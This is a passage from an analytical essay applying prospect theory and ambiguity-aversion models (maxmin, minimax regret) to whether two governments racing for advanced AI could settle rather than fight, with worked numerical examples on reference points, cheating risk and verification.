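Maresca's first proposition generalises the result. If each side counts from the whole prize and either β or δ is even slightly below 1, no settlement exists at some positive costs of fighting. He proves this by showing that A demands more than B will concede when the costs are zero, and that small enough costs cannot close the gap. In an even contest with a β of 0.95, no loss aversion or probability weighting, and costs of 0.01, A demands about 0.51 and B concedes only 0.49.

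He also gives a case with moderate values, where β is 0.83, λ is 1.5, δ is 0.85 and fighting costs each side 0.1. No settlement exists if A's chance of winning is between about one third and two thirds, but the gap between the two sides is at most one percentage point. It is widest in an even contest, where A demands 50.5 per cent and B will concede 49.5 per cent. If fighting cost each side 0.11 instead, they could settle on an equal split.

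The gap is wider with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. At costs of 0.1, the two sides cannot agree on a settlement for any p between about 6 and 94 per cent. In an even contest, they could agree only if the cost exceeded 0.2.

Maresca acknowledges that much of this is unsurprising. Both sides always face losses, so curvature makes both risk-seeking, and Fearon's result was never meant to cover risk-seeking states. He presents the effect of probability weighting as the new finding. Like other risk-seekers, both sides would be better off with an enforceable coin toss than with a fight.

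### Whether the costs of fighting are losses too

These formulas apply loss aversion to the prize but not to the costs of fighting, which is hard to justify for most wars. If losing half a province hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining it would please, losing soldiers and cities should also hurt more than the formulas assume.

Suppose the costs count as losses as well, so that A's cost reduces its payoff by λcA instead of cA. The least that A will accept is then

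1 − [w(1 − p) + cA]^(1/β),

and λ has disappeared. Loss aversion makes the settlement and the fight worse in the same proportion, so it does not affect the choice between them. In the even contest with costs of 0.1, the 1992 estimates now leave a narrow range, from about 0.49 to 0.51.

Adding the cost to each outcome before valuing it is arguably more faithful to prospect theory. Victory is then a loss of 0.1 and defeat a loss of 1.1. Loss aversion again cancels out, and the range runs from about 0.48 to 0.52.

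Two sides that each claim the whole prize can therefore settle in this contest, but the range of settlements both would accept is narrow. It disappears again if the cost to each side falls below about 0.09. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, A would demand at least 0.58 and B would concede at most 0.42, even with the costs counted as losses.

The government may not feel a cost as a loss if it already expects to pay it, as when it has budgeted for new data centres. It would probably feel a loss if an attack destroyed the data centres, or if a race led to a catastrophe.

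### When the sides claim less

Maresca's fuller model allows any reference points. If both sides measure gains and losses from an existing equal split, each could gain or lose half the prize by fighting, and each weighs the loss more heavily than the gain.

With the 1992 estimates, including the separate weighting of gains, an even chance of gaining half the prize is worth 0.23 and an even chance of losing half is worth −0.56. Subtracting a cost of 0.1 gives the fight a value of about −0.43, while the status quo is worth zero, so both sides refuse to fight. Each would accept as little as 35 per cent of the prize to avoid fighting, whereas a risk-neutral state would insist on at least 40 per cent.

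With the same numbers that lead to war when each side claims everything, two satisfied states are therefore more peaceful than the states in Fearon's model. Most of the difference comes from loss aversion, which no longer cancels out because a fight could now bring a gain as well as a loss.

The table gives the model's results between these extremes. It assumes an even contest, costs of 0.1 that do not count as losses, and the 1992 estimates.

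| Share that each side regards as its due | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35–65% |
| 60% | 39–61% |
| 70% | 43–57% |
| 80% | 47–53% |
| 100% | None |

The two sides can settle as long as neither believes it is due more than about 86 per cent of the prize. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, the limit would be about 76 per cent. On these estimates, incompatible claims alone are not enough to cause a war. When each side claims 80 per cent, an equal split disappoints both, but a defeat would disappoint them much more.

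The two sides can settle even if A claims everything, provided B is content with half. A then demands at least 55 per cent, and B will concede up to 65 per cent. They can also settle if one side uses Butler's power-based reference point and the other uses the equitable one. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 and regards 70 per cent as its due, while B regards an equal split as fair. Both would prefer any share for A between 54 and 74 per cent to a fight.

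Maresca's second proposition is that as any two of curvature, weighting and loss aversion become stronger without limit, the least that each side will accept approaches its reference point. Two sides whose claims add up to more than the whole prize will then fight, even at a high cost. The 1992 estimates are far from that limit.

Compatible claims don't guarantee peace either. In one of his examples, A claims nothing and is risk-neutral, while B regards 90 per cent of the prize as its due. With a β of 0.55 and a λ of 3, they can still fail to agree, because B is almost certain to be disappointed and is very willing to gamble to avoid it.

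A change in the balance of power can also start a war between states whose reference points stay the same. Maresca gives an example where each side claims everything and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.3. The two can settle when one side has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but not when its chance rises to 40 per cent. In the AI contest, a weaker country that was catching up could become harder to satisfy even if its ambitions had not grown, whereas in Fearon's model it would simply get a larger share.

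### Which reference point would apply to AI

Prospect theory does not identify the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that there was no formal theory of framing, the way people represent a choice to themselves. Levy calls it "highly subjective, poorly understood, and basically unexplored". McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov write in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences* that comparisons with others, present needs, expectations or past history can move the reference point away from the status quo. Each of these could matter for AI.

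The simplest candidate for the starting point is today's balance of chips, models and researchers. If both governments measured gains and losses from that balance, loss aversion would help to preserve it, even if it was very unequal. Suppose one country holds a quarter of the two countries' computing power but would win a fight half the time, and fighting would cost it a tenth of the total at stake. If it were risk-neutral, it would fight unless it got at least 40 per cent. If it takes its quarter as the starting point, the 1992 estimates give fighting a value of about −0.08, compared with zero for keeping what it has, so it prefers not to fight.

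But today's balance is a poor reference point in a fast-moving contest. Levy notes that reference points vary most when there is no stable status quo, and that people get used to gains faster than to losses. A country that pulls ahead may soon treat its lead as its own, while its rival still judges its position against the earlier balance. If an even balance became 70 to 30, a weaker country that still compared its share with half would be willing to fight for the old balance, provided its chance of winning was still 50 per cent, but one that had got used to having 30 per cent would not.

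This matters for Fearon's later argument that a state may give in to a series of small demands without ever fighting. Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, doubts that a state would rationally keep conceding until it is eliminated. Movsisyan argues that a state expecting to lose power resists because it becomes more willing to take risks and cares more about the future.

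How soon a country resists depends on how quickly its reference point moves. Suppose a country starts with half of the computing power and would always have a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight, whatever its share, at a cost of 0.1. On the 1992 estimates, it would fight once its share fell below 35 per cent if its reference point stayed at half. If it got used to each small concession before the next demand, its rival could push it down to about 20 per cent before it fought. In practice, losing computing power would also reduce its chance of winning, which would give it a reason to resist sooner.

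An expected lead is another possible reference point. Officials who believe their country will build AGI first may see an equal division as giving up half of a victory. But this is hard to reconcile with shared beliefs, because a government that knows it has an even chance of winning has no reason to expect 80 per cent of the prize. It might still hope for 80 per cent, or still hold an expectation it formed when its lead was larger. The country that used to be ahead could therefore be more willing to gamble.

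A government could also measure gains and losses from a standing that its country lost long ago. Suppose Beijing held 45 per cent of the prize but measured from a past in which China had 80 per cent. In the even contest with costs of 0.1, it would demand about 47 per cent and fight if it could not get it. A government that was risk-neutral, or that measured from the present, would keep the 45 per cent. Leaders in Washington might reason the same way as Beijing if they compared a shrinking lead with the dominance they remembered.

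McDermott and colleagues argue that the preferences in prospect theory evolved among animals searching for food. An animal that can't get enough to survive from a reliable feeding ground does better to try a riskier one that might provide enough. A government that believed it could not survive as the weaker power in AI would be in a similar position. Its reference point would be the share it thought it needed for security. It might gamble rather than accept an offer slightly below that share, even if the share was much less than half.

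These possibilities make the theory flexible but difficult to refute. An analyst can explain a government's decision to race by saying it was counting from a lead it expected, or its decision to settle by saying it had accepted the status quo. To make a prediction, the analyst has to identify the reference point beforehand, from speeches, internal documents or interviews. Levy also objects that prospect theory describes individuals. Officials in the same government may have different reference points, and the theory does not explain how they reach a joint decision or respond to a rival.

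### Whether diplomacy can change the reference point

Maresca concludes that changing what the two sides regard as their due may sometimes be more useful than sharing information or making promises more credible. On the 1992 estimates, in the even contest with costs of 0.1, persuading each government to regard 80 per cent as its due instead of 100 per cent would create a narrow bargaining range. Diplomats would not have to persuade both governments that half was fair.

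The terms of an agreement can also affect what counts as a loss. Under a limit on chips that neither has built yet, both countries would give up a possible gain, which should be easier to accept than an order to shut down data centres that are already running. This advantage would shrink once a government had announced its construction plans and begun to count on them.

An agreement that shares new benefits should likewise be easier to reach than one that trades concessions. Suppose each government gives up something worth 0.1 of the prize. With the 1992 estimates, it must receive something worth more than 0.25 in return before the exchange feels better than the status quo. Both might refuse a trade in which each gave up 0.1 and received 0.2, although they would accept the same net gain of 0.1 if they saw it as a share of new medicines or economic growth.

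Threats could move reference points in the wrong direction. Movsisyan quotes a warning from the political scientist Jeffrey Berejikian that a threat meant to deter an opponent can make it feel it is facing a loss, and so provoke the aggression the threat was supposed to prevent. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss might have this effect. If a government thought it would lose its AI programme unless it acted, it could become more willing to take a risk, even with a low chance of success. But if a threat applied only to some future step and left existing systems alone, the government could protect those systems by not taking that step.

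Governments can also have reasons to keep their claims high. In the even contest, a state that thinks it is owed half will concede up to 65 per cent to a rival that thinks it is owed everything. The rival gets a better deal because it feels entitled to more, so it has little incentive to lower its claim. Its leaders may also need public support, and McDermott and colleagues suggest that politicians can win support for risky policies by stressing threats to survival.

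Because people adjust to gains quickly and to losses slowly, the two governments should find it easier to agree before either has a large lead. Neither would then have to give up an advantage it had come to see as its own. But an early agreement would be no easier if each still counted on winning the whole prize.

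## When the odds of the fight are unknown

The examples so far assume that states know the odds of the fight, which is a strong assumption for a contest over advanced AI. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, argue that people struggle to assign precise probabilities when an outcome depends on rare events, other people's behaviour or new technology. The outcome of a race to build AGI depends on all three. Two governments with the same evidence might agree only that the United States has between a 30 and 70 per cent chance of winning. Whether this makes them more willing to settle depends on whether they dislike unknown odds or are attracted to them.

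### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people do not act as if they had a probability for every event. In the version of his example on the teaching website EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a one in three chance, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two in three. But most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because the chance of "black or yellow" is known to be two in three.

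No single probability for black can explain both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black is less likely than red, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that it is more likely. Yet Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that such behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that a simple rule can describe it.

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave one such rule a foundation in axioms. A person considers a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values an option f at its lowest expected utility over that set:

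J(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C.

This is *maxmin expected utility*. The worst case for a bet on black is that the urn holds no black balls, so that bet is worth less than a bet on red. The worst case for "red or yellow" is that the urn holds no yellow balls, which leaves a one in three chance of winning, compared with two in three for "black or yellow". The rule therefore produces both of the usual choices.

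One of the axioms, *uncertainty aversion*, concerns mixtures of bets. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If they toss a fair coin to pick the colour, they have a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Under the axiom, they must like the coin toss at least as much as either bet.

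Maxmin describes extreme caution. A more flexible rule puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best:

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace the idea of combining the worst and best cases back at least to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. The weight on the worst case, α, ranges from 0 (pure optimism) to 1 (maxmin). *Smooth ambiguity* models instead average over all the probabilities a person thinks possible, and count the unfavourable ones more heavily if the person dislikes ambiguity.

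### The bargaining range under ambiguity

Suppose two risk-neutral states both think that A's chance of winning lies between pL and pH, and both know exactly what a settlement would give them. They put the same weight α on the worst case. For A, the worst case is a chance of pL and the best is pH, so the least that A will accept is

αpL + (1 − α)pH − cA.

B does worst when A's chance is pH, so the most that B will concede is

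αpH + (1 − α)pL + cB.

The width of the bargaining range is the difference between them:

cA + cB + (2α − 1)(pH − pL).

If the odds are known, pH equals pL and the width of the range is cA + cB, as in Fearon's model. Ambiguity widens the range if α is above one half and narrows it if α is below. The table shows the results when A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 per cent and fighting costs each side 0.1.

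| Weight on the worst case (α) | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure caution) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 (pure optimism) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Two maxmin states settle more readily than two states that know they are evenly matched. Each fears that its chance of winning may be only 30 per cent, so each would accept a fifth of the prize to avoid fighting. Two pure optimists each count on a 70 per cent chance and demand 60 per cent of the prize, so no division satisfies both. When costs are small relative to the prize, a slight liking for ambiguity is enough to prevent a settlement. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, no division would satisfy both for any α below 0.475.

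Caution about unknown odds can offset a taste for risk. Two evenly matched states, each with a utility exponent of 2 and a fighting cost of 0.1, have no acceptable division if they know the odds. If they think instead that A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 per cent, and each judges a fight by its own worst case, fighting is worth 0.2 to each and an equal split is worth 0.25. They can agree on any division that gives each at least 45 per cent.

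If the two states have different attitudes, αA + αB − 1 replaces 2α − 1 in the formula. A purely optimistic state and a purely cautious one can therefore settle in this contest, but the optimistic state gets between 60 and 80 per cent of the prize.

A purely cautious (maxmin) state that thought its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent would give up the whole prize without a fight. Few governments would do that, so an α somewhat below 1 is probably more realistic. But even a moderately cautious state concedes more when it is less sure of the odds, which gives its rival a reason to keep its own strength unclear.

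These results depend on the ambiguity being about who would win. Suppose instead that both sides know they are evenly matched, but a race carries a risk of somewhere between 0 and 30 per cent of a catastrophe that would leave no prize for anyone. Suppose also that a settlement removes this risk and that racing costs each side a further 0.1 of the prize's value. Two pure optimists would assume no risk and could still agree on any division between 40 and 60 per cent, because both are optimistic about avoiding catastrophe rather than about beating the other. Two purely cautious states would assume a 30 per cent risk and could agree on any division between 25 and 75 per cent.

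### Optimism without disagreement

Ambiguity-seeking states behave much like mutually optimistic ones. In the example with a 30 to 70 per cent range, each pure optimist acts as if its own chance were 70 per cent. Their combined excess optimism of 0.4 exceeds their combined costs of 0.2, so there is no deal. For any α below one half, the excess is (1 − 2α)(pH − pL). Yet the two states agree that A's chance is between 30 and 70 per cent.

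Fey and Ramsay's objection to mutual optimism as a cause of war is roughly that each side should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that the other knows something, and revise its own estimate. This reasoning would not restrain two ambiguity-seeking states, because each already knows what the other believes and learns nothing about the odds from the other's willingness to fight.

New information would help only if it narrowed the range of probabilities. If joint tests of both countries' AI systems showed that A's chance of winning was between 45 and 55 per cent, two purely optimistic states could agree on any share for A in that same range. For two purely cautious states, the same tests would shrink the range of shares they could agree on from between 20 and 80 per cent to between 35 and 65 per cent, which still leaves plenty of room for a deal.

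The forum post *Ambiguity causes conflict* uses "ambiguity" to mean unclear commitments rather than unknown odds. It blames wars on such commitments, including Britain's to France before 1914. Germany thought Britain would probably stay out of a continental war, while France expected British support. The two therefore disagreed about the balance of power, and a clearer British commitment might have brought their estimates together.

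### Why a coin toss does not satisfy them

Two risk-seeking states would both prefer an enforceable coin toss for the whole prize to a costly fight. Two pure optimists would not, since in the example each values the toss at 0.5 and the fight at 0.6. Weighting the coin doesn't help, because each side wants at least a 60 per cent chance of winning.

The coin lacks the unknown odds that make the fight attractive. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Xia, 2020) gives an axiom for uncertainty-seeking people that reverses the one for uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them no better than either. Such a person would rather bet on one colour from an urn with an unknown mix of colours than toss a coin to choose the colour.

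A draw with unknown odds could replace the fight. An outsider might fill an urn with 100 balls, between 30 and 70 of them for A and the rest for B, without telling either side how many. Each pure optimist would value this draw at 0.7. As with the coin, someone would have to make the loser accept the result. Each state would also need to be sure that the other had not learned what was in the urn.

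The odds of success in AI research are also uncertain, so an agreement that gives most of the control to the first country to reach a milestone could also work. Two pure optimists who each think their chance of being first is between 30 and 70 per cent would prefer this agreement to a fight if it were enforceable and gave the winner more than 75 per cent of the control.

An outsider could not tell from a state's demands alone whether it liked ambiguity. Dickinson (2025), in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Attitude on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that a bargainer who likes risk can have the same minimum demand as a risk-neutral one with over-optimistic beliefs. An ambiguity-seeking bargainer could make that demand too. If a state in an even contest with costs of 0.1 insists on 60 per cent of the prize, it might have a utility exponent of about 1.8, believe that its chance of winning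 is 70 per cent, or be a pure optimist who thinks the chance is between 30 and 70 per cent.

Offering the states other gambles could distinguish these motives. Only the risk-seeking state would accept an enforceable fair coin toss. The pure optimist would value a bet on its rival's victory as highly as a bet on its own, while the state that was sure it had a 70 per cent chance of winning would value the bet on its rival much less.

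### Why cautious people do not bet

A fight is like a bet that also harms both sides, and economists have a similar result for betting. In *Sharing beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2000) consider people who can trade with each other and whose total wealth does not depend on the event they might bet on. If these people are risk-averse and each has a single probability for the event, they will bet whenever their probabilities differ. Billot and colleagues thought this was hard to reconcile with how little people bet. They proved that if people instead use the maxmin rule, no bet can benefit everyone if and only if there is at least one probability that they all think possible.

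Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent, and Ben thinks it is between 50 and 80 per cent. If both are cautious, Ben will pay at most 50 cents for the ticket, but Ann will not sell it for less than 60 cents. If they used the midpoints of their ranges, 45 and 65 per cent, they would trade at 55 cents. Even if both stayed cautious, they would trade if Ann's range were 30 to 40 per cent, because it would no longer overlap with Ben's.

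The same reasoning shows that maxmin states can often settle even when they disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its chance of winning between 55 and 85 per cent, B puts A's chance between 30 and 60 per cent, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. If they used the midpoints, A would demand at least 60 per cent of the prize and B would concede at most 55, so they would fight. If each judges the fight by its worst case, A accepts as little as 45 per cent and B concedes up to 70. Because their ranges overlap, they could settle even if neither would lose anything by fighting.

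Other forms of ambiguity aversion lead to similar results. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki studied people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Such people can share risks efficiently without betting if and only if at least one probability is among the most plausible to all of them.

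People who like ambiguity can bet against each other even when they share the same beliefs. Two pure optimists might both think an event has a probability between 30 and 70 per cent. Each would put up 50 cents, one betting that it will happen and the other that it won't, because each values the chance of winning the $1 pot at 70 cents.

### Evidence from lawsuits and contests

Models of lawsuits are a close counterpart to bargaining before a war, since the two sides can settle or pay for a trial. In the model of Chappe and Giraud (2014), in *Confidence, Optimism, and Litigation*, the defendant knows that the plaintiff would win with probability π. The plaintiff has the same estimate but does not fully trust it, and acts as if the probability were

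kπ + (1 − k)g,

where k is the plaintiff's confidence in the estimate and g is the plaintiff's optimism, both between 0 and 1. If π is 50 per cent and k is 0.6, a plaintiff with a g of 0.8 acts as if the chance were 62 per cent, and one with a g of 0.2 as if it were 38 per cent. If confidence falls to 0.4, these figures become 68 and 32 per cent. For a given offer, greater ambiguity therefore makes optimists more likely to go to trial and pessimists more likely to settle. A sufficiently optimistic plaintiff may never settle, especially when legal costs are low and the stakes are high.

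But the defendant also chooses how much to offer, and this can reverse the result. In the model, the defendant does not know how much each plaintiff has lost. Chappe and Giraud find that if plaintiffs respond strongly to better offers, greater ambiguity makes pessimists less likely to settle. This is probably because the defendant offers them less, and those with large losses refuse. A cautious state could face the same problem, since its caution widens the bargaining range but may also lead a poorly informed rival to offer too little.

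Kelsey and Melkonyan study ambiguity about how much a rival will spend. In the simplest version of their model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equally matched rivals who know what to expect from each other will each spend 25 on a prize worth 100. Both spend less under ambiguity, whether they are pessimists or optimists. A pessimist fears that the rival will spend so much that extra spending would achieve little, while an optimist hopes that the rival will spend so little that a small amount is likely to win.

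Suppose each rival thinks the other might spend anything from 5 to 100, gives half the weight to its best estimate, and divides the rest equally between the two extremes. In the model, each then spends about 20. This makes the race less wasteful, so the rivals would save less by settling. If they treated the contest as even and had no other costs, the bargaining range would narrow from 25–75 to 30–70 per cent.

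With more contestants, optimism can increase spending. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, the prize is again 100 and rivals might spend between 5 and 100. When there are between 4 and 16 players, those who put a weight of only 0.1 on the worst case spend more than they would without ambiguity. Ambiguity might therefore restrain a race between two governments but intensify one among several AI companies.

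Ambiguity can make some cautious contestants bid more. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) applies the maxmin rule to contestants who do not know how much their rivals value the prize. In an *all-pay auction*, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. More ambiguity in this auction lowers the bids of contestants who value the prize little but raises the bids of those who value it highly. In a *war of attrition*, where the prize goes to whoever holds out longest, ambiguity can reduce everyone's bids. If an AI race rewards the biggest spender, ambiguity could lead the government that most wants to win to spend more.

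*Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants invested significantly less when the prize's value was ambiguous than when it was risky with known odds. This supports the idea that ambiguity discourages competition, although participants were uncertain about the prize's value, not their chance of winning.

Data on real conflicts seem to show the same pattern. Bas and Schub's *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016) argues that states are on average more prudent when a war's outcome is harder to predict. Its measure of uncertainty accounts for the power of other states that might join in. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty across the international system lowers the estimated probability of conflict from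 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. The regional results for the probability of conflict are weaker, and some are not statistically significant.

The reviewer calls this behaviour ambiguity-averse, but the measure does not separate ambiguity from risk. A war with a known 50 per cent chance of victory has a very uncertain outcome but no ambiguity, and a risk-averse state would have reason to avoid it. Bas and Schub's finding is therefore evidence that states are cautious about uncertain wars, but not specifically that they dislike unknown odds.

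## When the settlement is the unknown

Cautious states settle more readily when the odds of a fight are unclear, provided they know what a settlement would give them. They might not know this under an agreement on AI. A government could not say how likely it was that its rival was secretly training a system, that a sudden breakthrough would give one side a decisive lead, or that a later government would let the deal lapse. If the outcome of settling is harder to predict than the outcome of fighting, a cautious state may prefer to fight.

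### How secure a settlement must be

Suppose two risk-neutral states agree to give A a share x of the prize and B the remaining 1 − x. Each believes it will keep its share with probability at least s and otherwise get nothing. Both are maxmin, so each judges every option by its worst case. As before, A's chance of winning a fight lies between pL and pH.

In A's worst case the settlement is worth sx and the fight pL − cA, so A will accept a share of at least (pL − cA)/s. By the same reasoning, B must keep at least (1 − pH − cB)/s. The two demands fit into one prize only if

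s ≥ 1 − (pH − pL) − cA − cB.

In an even contest with known odds and costs of 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each state, so they can settle only if s is at least 0.8. If s is 0.9, each demands 44 per cent of the prize and they can settle, but if s is 0.7, each demands 57 per cent, which together is more than the whole prize. If A's chance of winning could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, fighting is worth only 0.2 to each in the worst case, and an s of 0.4 is enough.

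| A's chance of winning | Least s if fighting costs each side 0.1 | Least s if fighting costs each side 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (known) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 30–70% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 20–80% | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Each percentage point of doubt about who would win a fight offsets a point of doubt about whether the settlement will hold. When the prize is so large that the damage from fighting looks small, two cautious states that know their odds of winning need an almost perfectly secure agreement before they will settle.

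### Why both sides can fear being cheated

The two states in this example agree about everything, including how likely cheating is. If they also had a single probability for each event, the danger of cheating would not rule out a settlement, because whatever one state lost to cheating, the other would gain. Suppose each state has a 30 per cent chance of cheating the other out of everything, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the deal will hold. An equal split is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5 to each state, the same as if the deal were certain to hold.

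If only B might cheat, with the same 30 per cent chance, an equal split is worth 0.35 to A and 0.65 to B. B can compensate A for the risk by offering a larger share. Both would prefer a settlement to a fight if A's share were between 57 and 86 per cent.

Under maxmin this no longer works. Suppose both states think each side's chance of successfully cheating is between 0 and 30 per cent. In A's worst case, B has a 30 per cent chance of cheating successfully and A has none. In B's worst case, the roles are reversed. Each therefore values an equal split at 0.35, and the values add up to only 0.7, because each state counts the danger of being cheated but not the matching chance of gaining by cheating. Giving one state a larger share would compensate it only by making the other worse off.

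States that are less cautious need less security. If each puts a weight α on its worst case and the rest on its best, which is that it gains from the other's loss, a settlement exists when

(2α − 1)[(1 − s) − (pH − pL)] ≤ cA + cB.

With known odds, costs of 0.1 and an α of 0.75, s must be at least 0.6 instead of 0.8. For two pure optimists, the effect is reversed. When the odds of a fight range from 30 to 70 per cent, they would reject every secure division. They would accept an equal split if s were 0.8 or lower, because each hopes to be the one that cheats. Such an agreement would probably not last.

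### What ambiguity adds to the commitment problem

With a single probability, the risk of cheating must be large to cause Fearon's commitment problem. In the even contest with costs of 0.1, B can compensate A unless B's chance of successfully cheating is above 60 per cent, at which point even the whole prize is worth less to A than fighting. Under maxmin, a settlement fails once each side thinks its probability of being cheated could exceed 20 per cent.

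The fear of being cheated is still a commitment problem in the broad sense, because a reliable enforcer would solve it, just as it would solve the problem caused by an expected shift in power. But ambiguity can make both sides fear being cheated at once, even when the balance of power is not expected to shift in either's favour. Even two governments that fully intend to keep their word can have this fear, since neither can rule out that the other will cheat. The remedy also differs, because evidence that rules out the worst possibilities can reassure a state even if its best guess about its rival does not change.

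In a related result from economics, Mukerji (1998) showed in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form* that dislike of ambiguity can explain why parties leave a contract incomplete. He studied the "hold-up" problem, in which a firm hesitates to invest because its partner could later demand better terms.

### Minimising regret instead

A government might worry less about the worst outcome than about making the wrong choice. *Regret* is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. This rule agrees with maxmin only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, though people sometimes confuse the two.

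In the even contest with known odds, fighting is worth 0.4. If s is 0.7, an equal split is worth 0.35 at worst and 0.5 if the deal is sure to hold. A state's maximum regret is therefore 0.05 if it settles and 0.1 if it fights. A state that minimizes its maximum regret would settle, although a maxmin state would fight.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares maxmin and minimax regret as rules for choosing between a known policy and an uncertain one that could turn out worse. Someone using maxmin always keeps the known policy, whereas someone using minimax regret judges the uncertain one by the midpoint of its range. In the even contest, using the midpoint lowers the s needed for an equal split from 0.8 to 0.6.

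Minimising regret does not always favour settlement, however. If A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the midpoint of the fight's value is still 0.4, so s must still be at least 0.6. Maxmin states would need an s of only 0.4. Unclear odds make maxmin states afraid of the fight, but a state that minimises regret also considers how much it might have won by fighting.

Awkwardly, the rule's choice can depend on options that nobody chooses, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out. Suppose the state in the example with an s of 0.7 could also start a crash programme, worth 0.6 if the settlement is insecure but only 0.2 if it is sure to hold. The greatest regret from the programme is 0.3, so the state rejects it. But having the option raises the greatest regret from settling to 0.25 and from fighting to 0.2, so the state now fights.

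It is also unclear how many people behave as maxmin predicts. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, put 1,500 Spaniards in groups of five, whose members could each contribute money to protect the group's savings from a thief. Some participants knew the odds of theft and of each possible cost of protection, while others had only partial information. A maxmin model predicted larger contributions under ambiguity, but the measured effect was zero. Risk-averse participants contributed less and expected others to contribute little. The sums were small and nobody could cheat on an agreement, so the experiment is weak evidence about treaties, but it is a reason not to assume that governments will behave as maxmin predicts.

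### Whether speed would bring clarity

If ambiguity makes agreement difficult, one response is to end the ambiguity sooner. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that the main danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge each other's capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares that period with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Much AI progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters that rivals cannot easily observe, and a state that fears the worst may think striking early is safer than falling behind.

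Kreps concludes that faster development could make the world more stable if rivals can see each other's progress. She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments and companies could run separate forecasting systems under shared rules and use them to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine. If the forecasts partly agreed, the two sides would have a common starting point for diplomacy.

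Her argument works best against mutual optimism, since two governments that overrate their chances need better information. For cautious governments, the effect depends on what the new information is about. If they learned from the race that they were evenly matched but remained just as unsure about cheating, the s they needed would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Clarity about the fight would then make a settlement harder to reach, so they would need clarity about compliance as well.

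Moving faster does not provide that clarity. Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness, with published test results and visible computing capacity. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not. She proposes small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware. States could take those steps without speeding up. The volume's editors also ask whether competition would make transparency less likely.

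In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do, and that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to delay releases for months. He also thinks fast progress could encourage a first strike, because the strategic situation might change within weeks and a government might believe its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

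The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If the period is already short, shortening it further gains little and leaves less time to develop ways to check an agreement.

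### Improving the worst case

Verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping to the rules, can make a settlement safer by deterring cheating. Even if some cheating continues, verification still helps, because a state that discovers the cheating early can leave the agreement before losing everything.

Suppose s is 0.7 and fighting on even terms is worth 0.4. An equal split is then worth only 0.35 in the worst case, less than fighting. But a state that catches its rival's violation in time can still fight on even terms. If inspectors are sure to catch at least 42 per cent of violations in time, the settlement's worst case rises to 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.42 × 0.4, or about 0.4, and an equal split becomes acceptable. A single method that catches at least 30 per cent would not be enough, but two such methods, if independent, would together catch at least 51 per cent.

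A maxmin state judges an inspection method by the lowest detection rate it considers possible. A device that would probably catch nine violations in ten, but might have a flaw that let every violation through, would add nothing. Trials in which experts try to defeat an inspection method could therefore matter as much as the method itself.

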